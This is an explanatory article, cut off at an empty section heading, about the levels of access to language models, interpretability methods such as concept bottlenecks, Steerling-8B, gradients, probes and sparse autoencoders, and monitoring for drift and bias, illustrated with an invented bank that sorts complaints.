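# Explaining and monitoring black-box and white-box language models in deployment

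## What do "black box" and "white box" mean for a language model?

A black box is a system that people can study only by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. A white box is a system whose internal workings they can inspect. The terms come from security research and software testing, and are now used in most discussions of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Many businesses use these models without having a copy. The provider, the company that trains or serves the model, keeps it on its own computers. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its product or work, sends text to the provider's programming interface (API) and gets text back.

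Business writing tends to conflate two problems under the name "black box". A deployer may have no access to the model's internals, or it may have complete access and still not understand them. A better contract can solve only the first problem, and much of the confusion about "open" models comes from expecting access to solve the second as well.

In an invented example, a bank uses a closed model, one whose internals the provider keeps private, to sort 10,000 customer complaints a day into eight categories, including fees, fraud and discrimination. At launch the model sorts 94% of complaints correctly, which leaves about 600 errors a day. Discrimination complaints make up 1% of the volume, or 100 a day, and the model misfiles 10 of them. Those 10 are one in sixty of the day's errors, so overall accuracy would barely fall if the model began to misfile many more discrimination complaints.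 A category-specific error is a fault concentrated in one class of cases, which an overall average can hide.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Software splits the complaint into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, which multiply them by large tables of numbers called weights. Current models mostly use an architecture called the transformer, whose central operation is attention. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, write it as

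$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

The model multiplies the token lists by three tables of weights to get the queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), and $d_q$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each token's query matches the other tokens' keys. The softmax function turns those scores into shares that add up to one, and each token's new list is an average of the values, weighted by those shares. In the complaint "they refused me because of my accent", attention can carry information about "refused" into the numbers that stand for "accent". Between attention steps, the lists pass through rows of units called neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation.

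After the last layer the model has a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. A program picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. For one of the bank's complaints, the answer might begin with "fees" at a probability of 0.71 and "discrimination" at 0.22. The bank's software would then most likely record "fees", and unless the provider returns the probabilities, nobody at the bank would know that "discrimination" was the second most likely option.

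Training adjusts the weights automatically, over a vast amount of text, until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. No programmer enters a rule such as "file under discrimination if the customer links a refusal to age, origin or disability". If the finished model behaves as though it followed such a rule, that behaviour results from billions of multiplications, using weights that also help process recipes and football reports. Even a complete and exact printout of the weights would therefore be useless to a complaints manager.

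### Access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the most widely used scheme for describing access to a model. With black-box access, a person can choose inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of output tokens. With white-box access, a person can see everything inside the model, including its weights and activations, and can train it further. The paper also describes an intermediate arrangement in which outsiders can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

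Training data falls outside all of these. Casper and colleagues class it, along with documentation, source code and internal test results, as "outside-the-box" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise treat information about a model as separate from access to it. Even white-box access typically leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. A bank that held the weights could therefore trace what happens inside the model when a complaint arrives, but could not check which texts taught it to respond that way.

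Each increase in access makes more methods possible. With queries alone, researchers can run test cases and search by hand for inputs that cause failures. To study the mechanisms inside the model, they need its weights and activations. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, which gives providers a reason to withhold even this limited grey-box access.

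Researchers disagree about how much a deployer loses by having only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends such access as the minimum for an informative audit and a good tool for many purposes. An auditor can put the same question to a model thousands of times, which would be impossible with a hiring committee, and the answers show how the system behaves. Casper and colleagues reply that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thought of, and that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while undesirable biases remain in its reasoning. Both points hold. The bank can use queries to establish how often the model misfiles complaints similar to those the bank has tested, provided the provider keeps serving the same model, but the results are much weaker evidence of why the model misfiles them.

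### Intelligibility

Researchers often separate models that people can understand directly from models that need a further method to explain them. Atakishiyev and colleagues give linear regression and small decision trees as the usual examples of direct understanding. A scorecard is a system of that kind. It might add three points if a complaint contains "discriminated" and two if it mentions a disability, then send everything above four points to a specialist team. Its general form is

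$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

where $f_0$ is a starting value and each $f_i$ gives the points for one feature $x_i$ of the case. Anyone can redo the sum, and the sum is the decision.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a language model as transparent by design only if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one of them changes the output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a tool applied to a finished model, and it approximates what the model does. Some designs meet the test only in part. They pass the input through a layer of named concepts, such as "mentions a disability", but also let some unnamed information bypass that layer through a side channel, because performance suffers without it. Steerling-8B is a recent attempt to build a whole language model around readable concepts.

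| System | What the deployer can see | Can a person read how the input leads to the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard the bank built itself | Every feature and its points | Yes |
| Closed model behind an interface | Text in and out, sometimes token probabilities | No |
| Open-weight model | Weights and activations, usually not the training data | No, though post-hoc methods recover parts |
| Model built around readable concepts | Depends on whether the provider releases the weights | Partly, as far as the output depends on the named concepts |

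Whether a model is simple and whether its users can inspect it are independent. A vendor can sell a scorecard but keep the points secret, so the model is a black box to the buyer even though it is simple.

### Why open weights do not make a model readable

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. A bank could run Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own servers and record every activation for every complaint. The bank would then have full white-box access, but the recording would be a very long list of unlabelled numbers, and finding out what any of them does would take experiments.

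Since October 2026, researchers have disputed how far those experiments can get. Many had believed that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts and so are not worth interpreting. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed the opposite as a working hypothesis. Its preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Work at Anthropic also supports this hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in their study promotes the name "John" in two unrelated settings: texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks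 passwords, and texts about the Gospel of John.

Even if all this is right, a model's decisions are still hard to read, because each one involves so many neuron activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But the remainder comes to 320 neurons for each token in each layer, as inneratom-ai (2026) explains in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. A complaint of 200 tokens would involve 64,000 activations per layer, not counting a block of neurons that the experiment left untouched. inneratom-ai ran the same kind of test on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about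 twenty times as many as the smallest.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one critic of the essay, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, said that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. That figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A person can know what most of the parts do individually and still know very little about how they combine to file a complaint under "fees".

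### The deployed stack

The model is also only one part of the system that answers the bank's request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides a deployed system into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer. The model layer is the weights, which a provider can retrain or compress. The system layer includes the system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request), safety classifiers (smaller models that screen inputs or outputs), retrieval (a search that adds documents to the input) and routing (the choice of which model handles a request). The surface layer covers differences between products that share a model name, such as a chatbot and an API.

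The bank and the provider each control part of the stack. The bank writes the prompt that lists its eight categories and chooses which handling guidelines to retrieve. The provider controls the weights, the routing and its own classifiers, and may add instructions that the bank never sees. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers, and none disclosed in its API responses which route a request had taken. Casper and colleagues point out that an outsider with black-box access cannot test filters separately from the model behind them.

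An explanation of the model alone can therefore miss the cause of an output. Suppose a customer's complaint quotes a racial slur that a branch employee used. The provider's safety classifier blocks the text, so the bank's software receives no valid category and files the complaint under "other" by default. An analyst who asked which words led the model to choose "other" would get a wrong answer, because the bank's software assigned that category, not the model. The error would mainly affect complaints of discrimination, where customers have the most reason to quote slurs. Running an open-weight model does not remove the problem, but it lets the bank log each component and check which one produced the category.

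### Faithful and plausible explanations

Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it matches human reasoning. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Suppose a customer complains that the bank closed their account after they showed a foreign passport, and then charged them £30. The bank's model files the complaint under "fees". "The customer disputes a £30 charge" is a plausible explanation. But suppose deleting the sentence about the £30 leaves the category unchanged, while deleting the words "Fees and charges" from the footer of the bank's web form changes it to "discrimination". A faithful explanation would have to name the footer, even if a complaints manager found that odd.

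Staff who believed the plausible explanation would rewrite the definition of the fees category, and the web form would keep causing errors. Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a model can give a wrong answer along with an accurate account of how it reached that answer.

Checking faithfulness is hard because nobody can directly observe the model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. The deletion test in the footer example is one such proxy. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models can react to a missing comma, and can still predict a text's sentiment after every word that expressed it is removed. A single deletion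 is therefore some evidence about the cause, but not proof. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since there may be no explanation that can meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

### Drift and bias

Everything so far concerns a system at one moment. Drift is change over time, and a formula for accuracy shows the places where it can enter. Let $A_t$ be the share of cases the system gets right at time $t$:

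$$A_t = \sum_x P_t(x) \sum_y P_t(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[f_t(x) = y]$$

Here $P_t(x)$ is how often the input $x$ arrives, $P_t(y \mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ is the right answer to it, and $f_t(x)$ is the answer the system gives. The last term is one when the two answers match and zero otherwise.

Data drift is a change in $P_t(x)$. For example, the bank introduces an overdraft charge and receives many complaints about it, in wording the model handles poorly. Concept drift is a change in $P_t(y \mid x)$, in what counts as right. If the bank decides that refusing customers who lack a smartphone is discrimination, a label that used to be correct for a letter about such a refusal becomes wrong. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites studies of clinical prediction models in which such drift significantly worsened performance when nobody recalibrated or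 retested the model.

The third kind is a change in the served system, $f_t$. The bank can cause it by editing its own prompt or its retrieved documents, and the provider can also cause it. Terms for the provider's changes vary. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) uses "version drift" for any update or retuning that alters behaviour. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, reserves that term for changes in how a provider delivers the same model, such as new safety filters or default settings, and uses "product drift" when a different model takes over the name or the provider withdraws the old one. A deployer can ask for a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model, but this does not by itself fix the surrounding system. A provider may also make a silent update, which changes behaviour without disclosure.

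Bias, in the sense that matters for monitoring, is a systematic difference between groups of people in how a system treats them or in how often it errs. A difference in treatment shows up when an auditor changes only a personal attribute. Facchini gave models the same startup pitch with founders who differed in gender, origin and university, and asked whether and how much to invest. A difference in error compares groups $a$ and $b$ directly:

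$$\Delta = P(\hat{y} \neq y \mid G = a) - P(\hat{y} \neq y \mid G = b)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the system's answer, $y$ the right one and $G$ the person's group. A system can pass on treatment and fail on error. The bank's model might ignore customers' names entirely, so that swapping one for another changes nothing, and still misfile more complaints from people writing in a second language because it copes badly with their phrasing.

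### Single decisions and systems over time

When a customer asks why the bank mishandled a complaint, the question is about one decision. To answer it, someone reads the letter, checks what each part of the system did, and perhaps computes an explanation. Monitoring measures how often errors occur, whom they affect, and whether the rate is changing. It requires many cases, each with a ground-truth label, which is the category that a person or a later event establishes as correct.

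Neither explaining nor monitoring can replace the other. The model makes 600 errors on an ordinary day, so a reviewer who finds a misfiled complaint cannot tell from that letter alone whether anything has changed. If the model found only 60 of the day's 100 discrimination complaints, a monitor that tracked the category separately could raise an alarm, but the count would not show whether the provider, the bank's own prompt or the customers' wording had caused the drop. An audit at launch cannot answer these questions either. Facchini describes an audit result as a dated claim about an object that the provider controls, and the bank's 94% is such a claim, dated to the day of launch.

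## Can a language model be built so that people can read its reasons?

The best-known argument for building models that people can read comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, she argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model in every case, because it would then be a readable model itself and nobody would need the original. The explanation is therefore wrong in some cases, and the reader cannot tell which.

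Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, has a secret formula. A short list of rules using only age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as well. Rudin proposed that nobody deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model performs equally well.

That evidence came mostly from tables, in which every column already has a meaning, whereas a letter is free text. Gao and colleagues note that models transparent by construction have historically been too limited for complex language tasks. Suppose a customer of the bank writes: "I came in with my guide dog and the man at the counter told me the branch was closed. Ten people were still in the queue." A scorecard that adds points for "discriminated" and "disability" would give this letter no points. The bank could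 add "guide dog" to the list, but the scorecard would still miss letters that described discrimination in words not on the list. A language model handles such letters far better, so researchers have tried to keep that ability and build the readable part into the model.

### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the main design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. It splits a decision into two steps:

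$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y$$

A neural network $\phi$ takes the input $x$ and gives each concept on a fixed list a score between 0 and 1. A second function $\psi$ computes the output $y$ from those scores and nothing else. If $\psi$ is linear, the total for category $y$ is

$$s_y = b_y + \sum_i w_{y,i}\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the score of concept $i$, $w_{y,i}$ is its weight for that category, and $b_y$ is a starting value.

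Suppose $\phi$ scores the guide-dog letter 0.9 for "service refused", 0.8 for "customer has a disability" and 0.1 for "disputes a charge". The discrimination category starts from zero and has weights of 3, 4 and −1 for these concepts, so its total is 2.7 + 3.2 − 0.1 = 5.8. The fees category also starts from zero and has a weight of 5 for the disputed charge and zero for the other two concepts, so its total is 0.5. The model therefore files the letter under discrimination, and a manager can see that the disability concept contributed most. If that concept is wrong, the manager can set it to zero, which lowers the discrimination total to 2.6.

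The second step is as readable as a scorecard, but the first is still an ordinary neural network and doesn't show how it produced the 0.8. Training such a model also takes more work, because the examples need labels for the concepts as well as the final category.

### How information gets past the names

A strict bottleneck throws away whatever its list of concepts does not cover. This is why many designs add a side channel, or residual, of unnamed information $z$, so that $y = \psi(c, z)$. Accuracy recovers, but the readable part may then do little of the work. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured this by running each model twice, once normally and once with the side channel's content replaced by values that do not depend on the input. Their score is the share of cases in which the prediction stays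 the same:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[y_x = \bar{y}_x]\big]$$

Here $y_x$ is the normal prediction and $\bar{y}_x$ is the prediction made without the side channel's information. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts were sufficient. One reason is that a weighted sum cannot express "one or the other but not both", so a model with a linear second step learns to send such combinations through the side channel.

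Some of this reliance is avoidable. Debot and Marra added a penalty for it to a linear model that judged whether people in photographs looked young. The penalty lowered accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the model's largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to attributes such as grey hair. Their experiments covered only images, so they do not show how large the effect is in language models.

Leakage is harder to spot because it happens inside the named scores. Training that rewards accuracy can lead $\phi$ to give "formal tone" a score of 0.9 for formal letters by native speakers and 0.6 for equally formal letters by other people, and $\psi$ can then use the difference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Changing the concept's score still changes the output by the predicted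 amount, but the name describes only part of what the score contains, so a bank that checked for bias by reading only the names would miss this kind.

Rounding every score to yes or no leaves much less room for hidden information. In its review of earlier work, *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the two steps separately on yes-or-no concepts resists leakage but makes the model significantly less accurate, while continuous scores raise accuracy but leak.

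### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a language model with 8 billion weights that uses the bottleneck idea. Madsen and colleagues, who built it, say earlier models of this kind were much smaller and had far fewer concepts.

To build a list of concepts, they first split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with words and phrases. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and a language model scored the groups for coherence and named those that passed. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts, including about 80 for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages, and people checked samples.

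After the last transformer layer, an ordinary model multiplies the list of numbers at each position, $h$, by the output weights to score every possible token. Steerling-8B first rewrites $h$ as a sum:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$$

Each named concept $i$ has a direction $K_i$, a list of numbers fixed in training. Its score at this position is $k_i$. The term $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that emerged in training without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any position. People use sparse autoencoders, a post-hoc tool, to look for such directions in a model that is already trained, whereas Steerling-8B has them from the start.

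The last step only multiplies and adds, so the score of an output token $y$ splits exactly into three parts:

$$\ell_y = N_y + U_y + R_y, \qquad N_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k}, \quad U_y = W_y \cdot \hat{u}, \quad R_y = W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Here $W_y$ holds the output weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. $N_y$ is the part from named concepts, $U_y$ the part from unnamed concepts and $R_y$ the part from the residual. Each named concept contributes $k_i\,(W_y \cdot K_i)$, and a user can rank the concepts by this amount.

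The exact sum does not show that the concepts are useful, because $\varepsilon$ is the remainder and the three parts would add up to $\ell_y$ with any set of concepts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the split can be algebraically exact but explain little in practice if the residual accounts for most of the prediction. The split also begins at $h$, so it does not explain how the transformer layers computed $h$. The team does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

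Steerling-8B can also trace an output back to the prompt. Deletion tests can be misleading for this purpose because most language models never train on text with gaps, so their reaction to a deleted word may be a side effect of the deletion. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. In use, it starts from a block of 64 masks and fills them one at a time, beginning where its confidence is highest. A mask therefore represents an unknown token. To score a prompt token, the attribution method starts with the numbers that represent a mask, changes them in small steps to those that represent the token, and adds up the effect on the output.

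The link to training data is much weaker. Software searches the 11 billion stored passages for those most similar to the output. Guide Labs' release note, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes these passages as the training data that "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues state that the method measures similarity, not cause. The search also depends on a separate small network that converts Steerling-8B's internal numbers into the format of the stored index.

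Since each concept has a direction, a user can steer the model by adding that direction to its internal numbers to get more of the concept, or subtracting it to get less. Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 concepts and had a language model grade the resulting texts from 0 to 2, separately for the presence of the concept and for quality. At the end of the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Roughly a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. Further training that included practice in steering raised the scores to 1.25 and 1.06, for a combined score of 1.15. Prompting had scored about the same on the earlier version (1.16) without any access to the internals.

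### How much the named concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of an output comes from the concept module, as opposed to the residual, by comparing the sizes of the three parts:

$$\text{share} = \frac{|N_y| + |U_y|}{|N_y| + |U_y| + |R_y|}$$

The average was 88% for the base model and 89% after the team trained it to follow instructions. Both figures include named and unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for named concepts, so 89% is only an upper limit on their share. Suppose the token "fees" scores 6.2, of which named concepts supply 3.0, unnamed concepts 2.5 and the residual 0.7. The module's share is 5.5 out of 6.2, or 89%, but the concepts that a manager could read supply only 48%. Like overall accuracy, the average would hardly change if the residual dominated only in letters about discrimination.

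The residual is also hard to do without. Guide Labs found that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But smaller models trained without one were clearly worse, and the team kept the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, the smaller models' accuracy levelled off at around 31% without a residual, instead of 36% (guessing would give 25%).

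There are also signs of leakage. During training, the team often replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels, which discourages the model from using the scores for anything else. When they gradually phased this out in a small model, a language model graded the match between each concept's name and the words it favoured at about 2.6 out of 5, instead of 3.7. The full model reached 3.8 after instruction training, but that training also nearly doubled the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts. This suggests that some information that belongs under a named concept is also carried by unnamed ones, which people can't read.

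People found the names fairly convincing. In the first part of a study, nine people saw only the words most typical of a concept's passages and tried to name the concept. Across 100 concepts, they rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In the second part, eight people rated competing names for 34 concepts without knowing where each name came from. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from similar concepts.

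This study tested whether a name fits a list of words, but a complaints manager would need to know whether the model gives the concept a high score in the right letters. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts, which means the model scores a passage that contains a concept higher than one that doesn't 96.2% of the time. Even at that accuracy, most flags can be wrong when a concept is rare. A detector of about this quality could catch 90 of the bank's 100 daily discrimination complaints while also flagging 990 of the other 9,900. All 1,080 flags would come with a readable concept score, but only one in twelve would be right.

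The training labels were also uneven. A language model graded the labelling software's choices on new passages and gave them an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. So Steerling-8B can reproduce its labels faithfully and still be wrong about a letter.

### What the readable structure costs

Madsen and colleagues' central claim is that the concept module has a "small, fixed" cost, one that does not grow with the model. To test it, they trained models with backbones of about 10 million to 5 billion weights. Some predicted the next token and others used diffusion, and the team trained both types with and without the concept module. They then fitted the lowest prediction error $L$ achievable with an amount of computation $C$:

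$$L(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

A more negative $\alpha$ means error falls faster as computation grows. Adding the module changed $\alpha$ from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. By this measure, the readable models improve faster, but Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to a distortion in the results for the smallest models. Because the library has a fixed size, the module makes up 89% of the smallest model's weights but only 4% of Steerling-8B's, which makes the smallest models look worse than they otherwise would.

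The team describes the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the amounts they list for these runs span only about a factor of 50. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of those runs. The team's best curve predicted an error of 2.61 for it, fairly close to the actual 2.72. However, they report no otherwise identical 8-billion-weight model without the concept module, so their estimate of how much the module hurts performance at that size is an extrapolation.

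Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8. The claim that it comes within about 10% of its peers is based on these averages. It beat LLaMA 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but was far behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3). The gap is larger for the version trained to follow instructions, which most businesses would use. That version averaged 33.6 on six tests, about a quarter lower than the 45.4 averaged by five peers.

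All these results come from Guide Labs, which offers Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity and stands to benefit from them. The company has released the weights, so outsiders can check its claims. Even if the results hold up, the models in the comparison date from 2023 to early 2025, and today's leading models are far more capable. Nobody has yet shown that a model at that level can be built this way.

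### Prototypes and word senses

PRISM, which Ley and colleagues presented in 2026, gives reasons in a different form. It builds each prediction from a small number of learned prototypes. According to Madsen and colleagues, each prototype corresponds to a group of similar training examples, and its weight cannot be negative, so it can only add support. The reason for filing a letter under discrimination would resemble a list of precedents. This might suit staff who are used to working from past cases, though they would still have to decide how the cases are alike.

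Backpack models, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2023, use word senses instead. As Gao and colleagues explain, every item in the vocabulary has several fixed vectors for its different meanings, and the model predicts from a weighted sum of them:

$$y = \mathrm{Unembed}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v^{(i)}_{\text{sense}}\Big)$$

Here $v^{(i)}_{\text{sense}}$ is a sense vector, $\alpha_i(x)$ is its weight in this text, and "Unembed" turns the sum into token scores. "Charge" might have one vector for a price and another for an accusation, and a reader could see which of them counted towards "fees". However, the weights come from attention over the whole text, which is no easier to explain than in any other transformer. In Steerling-8B and PRISM too, people can read the final sum but not the computation that decides what goes into it.

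### Extracting facts and applying a rule

A business can make the final step of a decision readable without a specially built language model. It can use any model, including a closed one, to extract stated facts from a text, and then apply a simple rule or scorecard to those facts to make the decision.

To sort the earlier letter about the closed account, the foreign passport and the £30 charge, the bank's software asks a language model three fixed questions. Did the bank refuse or withdraw a service? Does the customer link this to a personal characteristic, such as nationality or disability? Does the customer dispute a charge? The model must answer each question with yes, no or unclear, and quote the sentence it relied on. If the first two answers are yes, the bank's rule files the letter under discrimination. Otherwise, if the third answer is yes, the rule files it under fees. Any letter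 with an unclear answer goes to a person.

| Step | Result for this letter | Explained? |
|---|---|---|
| The language model extracts the facts | Service withdrawn: yes. Linked to nationality: yes. Charge disputed: yes | No. Staff can check the answers against the quotations, but cannot see how the model reached them |
| The rule picks the category | Discrimination | Yes, completely. The first two answers were yes, and the rule puts discrimination before fees |

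The second answer already involves a judgement. The customer wrote that the bank closed the account *after* seeing the passport, but didn't say it was *because* of the passport. If the model infers a link, the letter goes to the discrimination team. Otherwise, it goes to fees. The rule is fully readable in both cases, but the model makes the hard part of the decision before the rule runs.

Small extraction errors also add up. If the model correctly finds each of two required facts 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it finds both only about 90% of the time. But the errors are easier to locate, because staff who find a misfiled letter can see whether an extracted fact or the rule was wrong. The scorecard can also supply reasons for decisions that require them, such as those in the adverse-action notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit, but these reasons are only as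 accurate as the facts it received.

Cagliyan and colleagues built a similar system for images. One model describes a picture in words, and a second model, trained separately, classifies the picture from the words alone. They removed class names from the descriptions because otherwise the first model could pass on the answer. A bank faces the same risk if it asks a model for the facts and a recommended category together, since the model may choose facts that fit its recommendation. The bank would be safer asking only for the facts and leaving the category names out of the prompt. The image experiment supports separating the two steps, but it gives little evidence of how well a simple rule would do, because the second model is also a neural network.

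The rule also uses only the answers it receives. If a cashier mocks a customer's accent but still serves them, all three answers may be "no", and the rule has no category for the letter. The bank could add a question about insults or send such letters to a person. If it lets the language model choose a category for them instead, it has added a side channel, and it should count the letters that go through it.

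## What can be explained when the weights are open?

Most open-weight models have no readable layer built in, so a bank that downloads one has to compute its own explanations. It can trace an output back through the layers with gradients, train probes or sparse autoencoders on the activations, or edit the activations and see what changes.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if someone changed an input very slightly. Computing it requires the weights, because the software works backwards through every layer from output to input. Take the letter about the closed account, the foreign passport and the £30 charge, which the bank's model filed under "fees". Let $s$ be the model's score for "fees" and $x_i$ the list of numbers that stands for token $i$. A simple attribution is

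$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

One forward and one backward pass give a score for every token, whereas a deletion test needs a new run for each word. If the highest scores fell on "Fees and charges" in the footer of the web form, an analyst would know to check the footer.

A gradient can miss a cause that is already at full strength. Suppose the footer supplies two units of evidence for "fees", but the score stops rising after one, so that $s = \min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is the attribution, yet without the footer the score would fall from 1 to 0. A method called integrated gradients deals with this much as Steerling-8B's prompt attribution does, by moving in small steps from a baseline $x'$ to the real input. It averages the gradients along the way:

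$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average of 0.5, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives the correct answer of 1. The attributions of all the tokens add up to $s(x) - s(x')$ for any baseline, but changing the baseline can change how the total is divided among them. Most models, unlike Steerling-8B, have no trained stand-in for a missing token, so the analyst has to choose a baseline.

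Madsen and colleagues also object that attribution often measures sensitivity to small changes, which may differ from the effect of a change people care about, such as the customer never mentioning the passport. A high score for the footer is therefore a good reason to delete the footer and run the model again, but it cannot replace that test.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The bank could run 2,000 letters through the model, record the activations $h$ at one layer, label each letter by whether the writer's first language is English, and fit

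$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the software learns only $w$ and $b$. If half the letters come from each group and the probe classifies 90% of new letters correctly, the activations contain information about the writer's first language.

The result does not show that the model uses this information to categorize complaints. Language models learn to predict the next word, and a writer's phrasing helps with that whether or not it affects the category. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with second-language writing, such as money transfers, if most of the second-language writers in the sample complained about them.

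A company that wants to flag personal data only needs a detector that works, whatever the model does with the information. In October 2025, Goodfire published an account of putting probes for this purpose into production with Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer. Providers have another reason to want probes, which read a model's activations and so would not depend on what it writes. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team expects outputs and written reasoning to reveal fewer problems as models do more of their work without writing it down.

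### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for concepts without labels. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $f$ are the strengths of the dictionary's directions, and the columns of $W_d$ are the directions themselves. Training minimises

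$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training usually fixes the length of each direction, because otherwise shrinking $f$ and enlarging $W_d$ would reduce the penalty without using fewer directions. A person or a language model then reads the passages in which a direction is most active and names the direction. The bank might find a direction that is active for both "he only spoke to my husband" and "they made me feel I shouldn't be there", a pattern no one had thought to label.

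The name is a guess based on examples, and the part of $h$ that the dictionary does not reconstruct may affect the decision. Changing $\lambda$ or the dictionary size also changes the directions. Madsen and colleagues add that a direction can help reconstruct an activation without corresponding to anything the model uses in its computation.

### Editing activations

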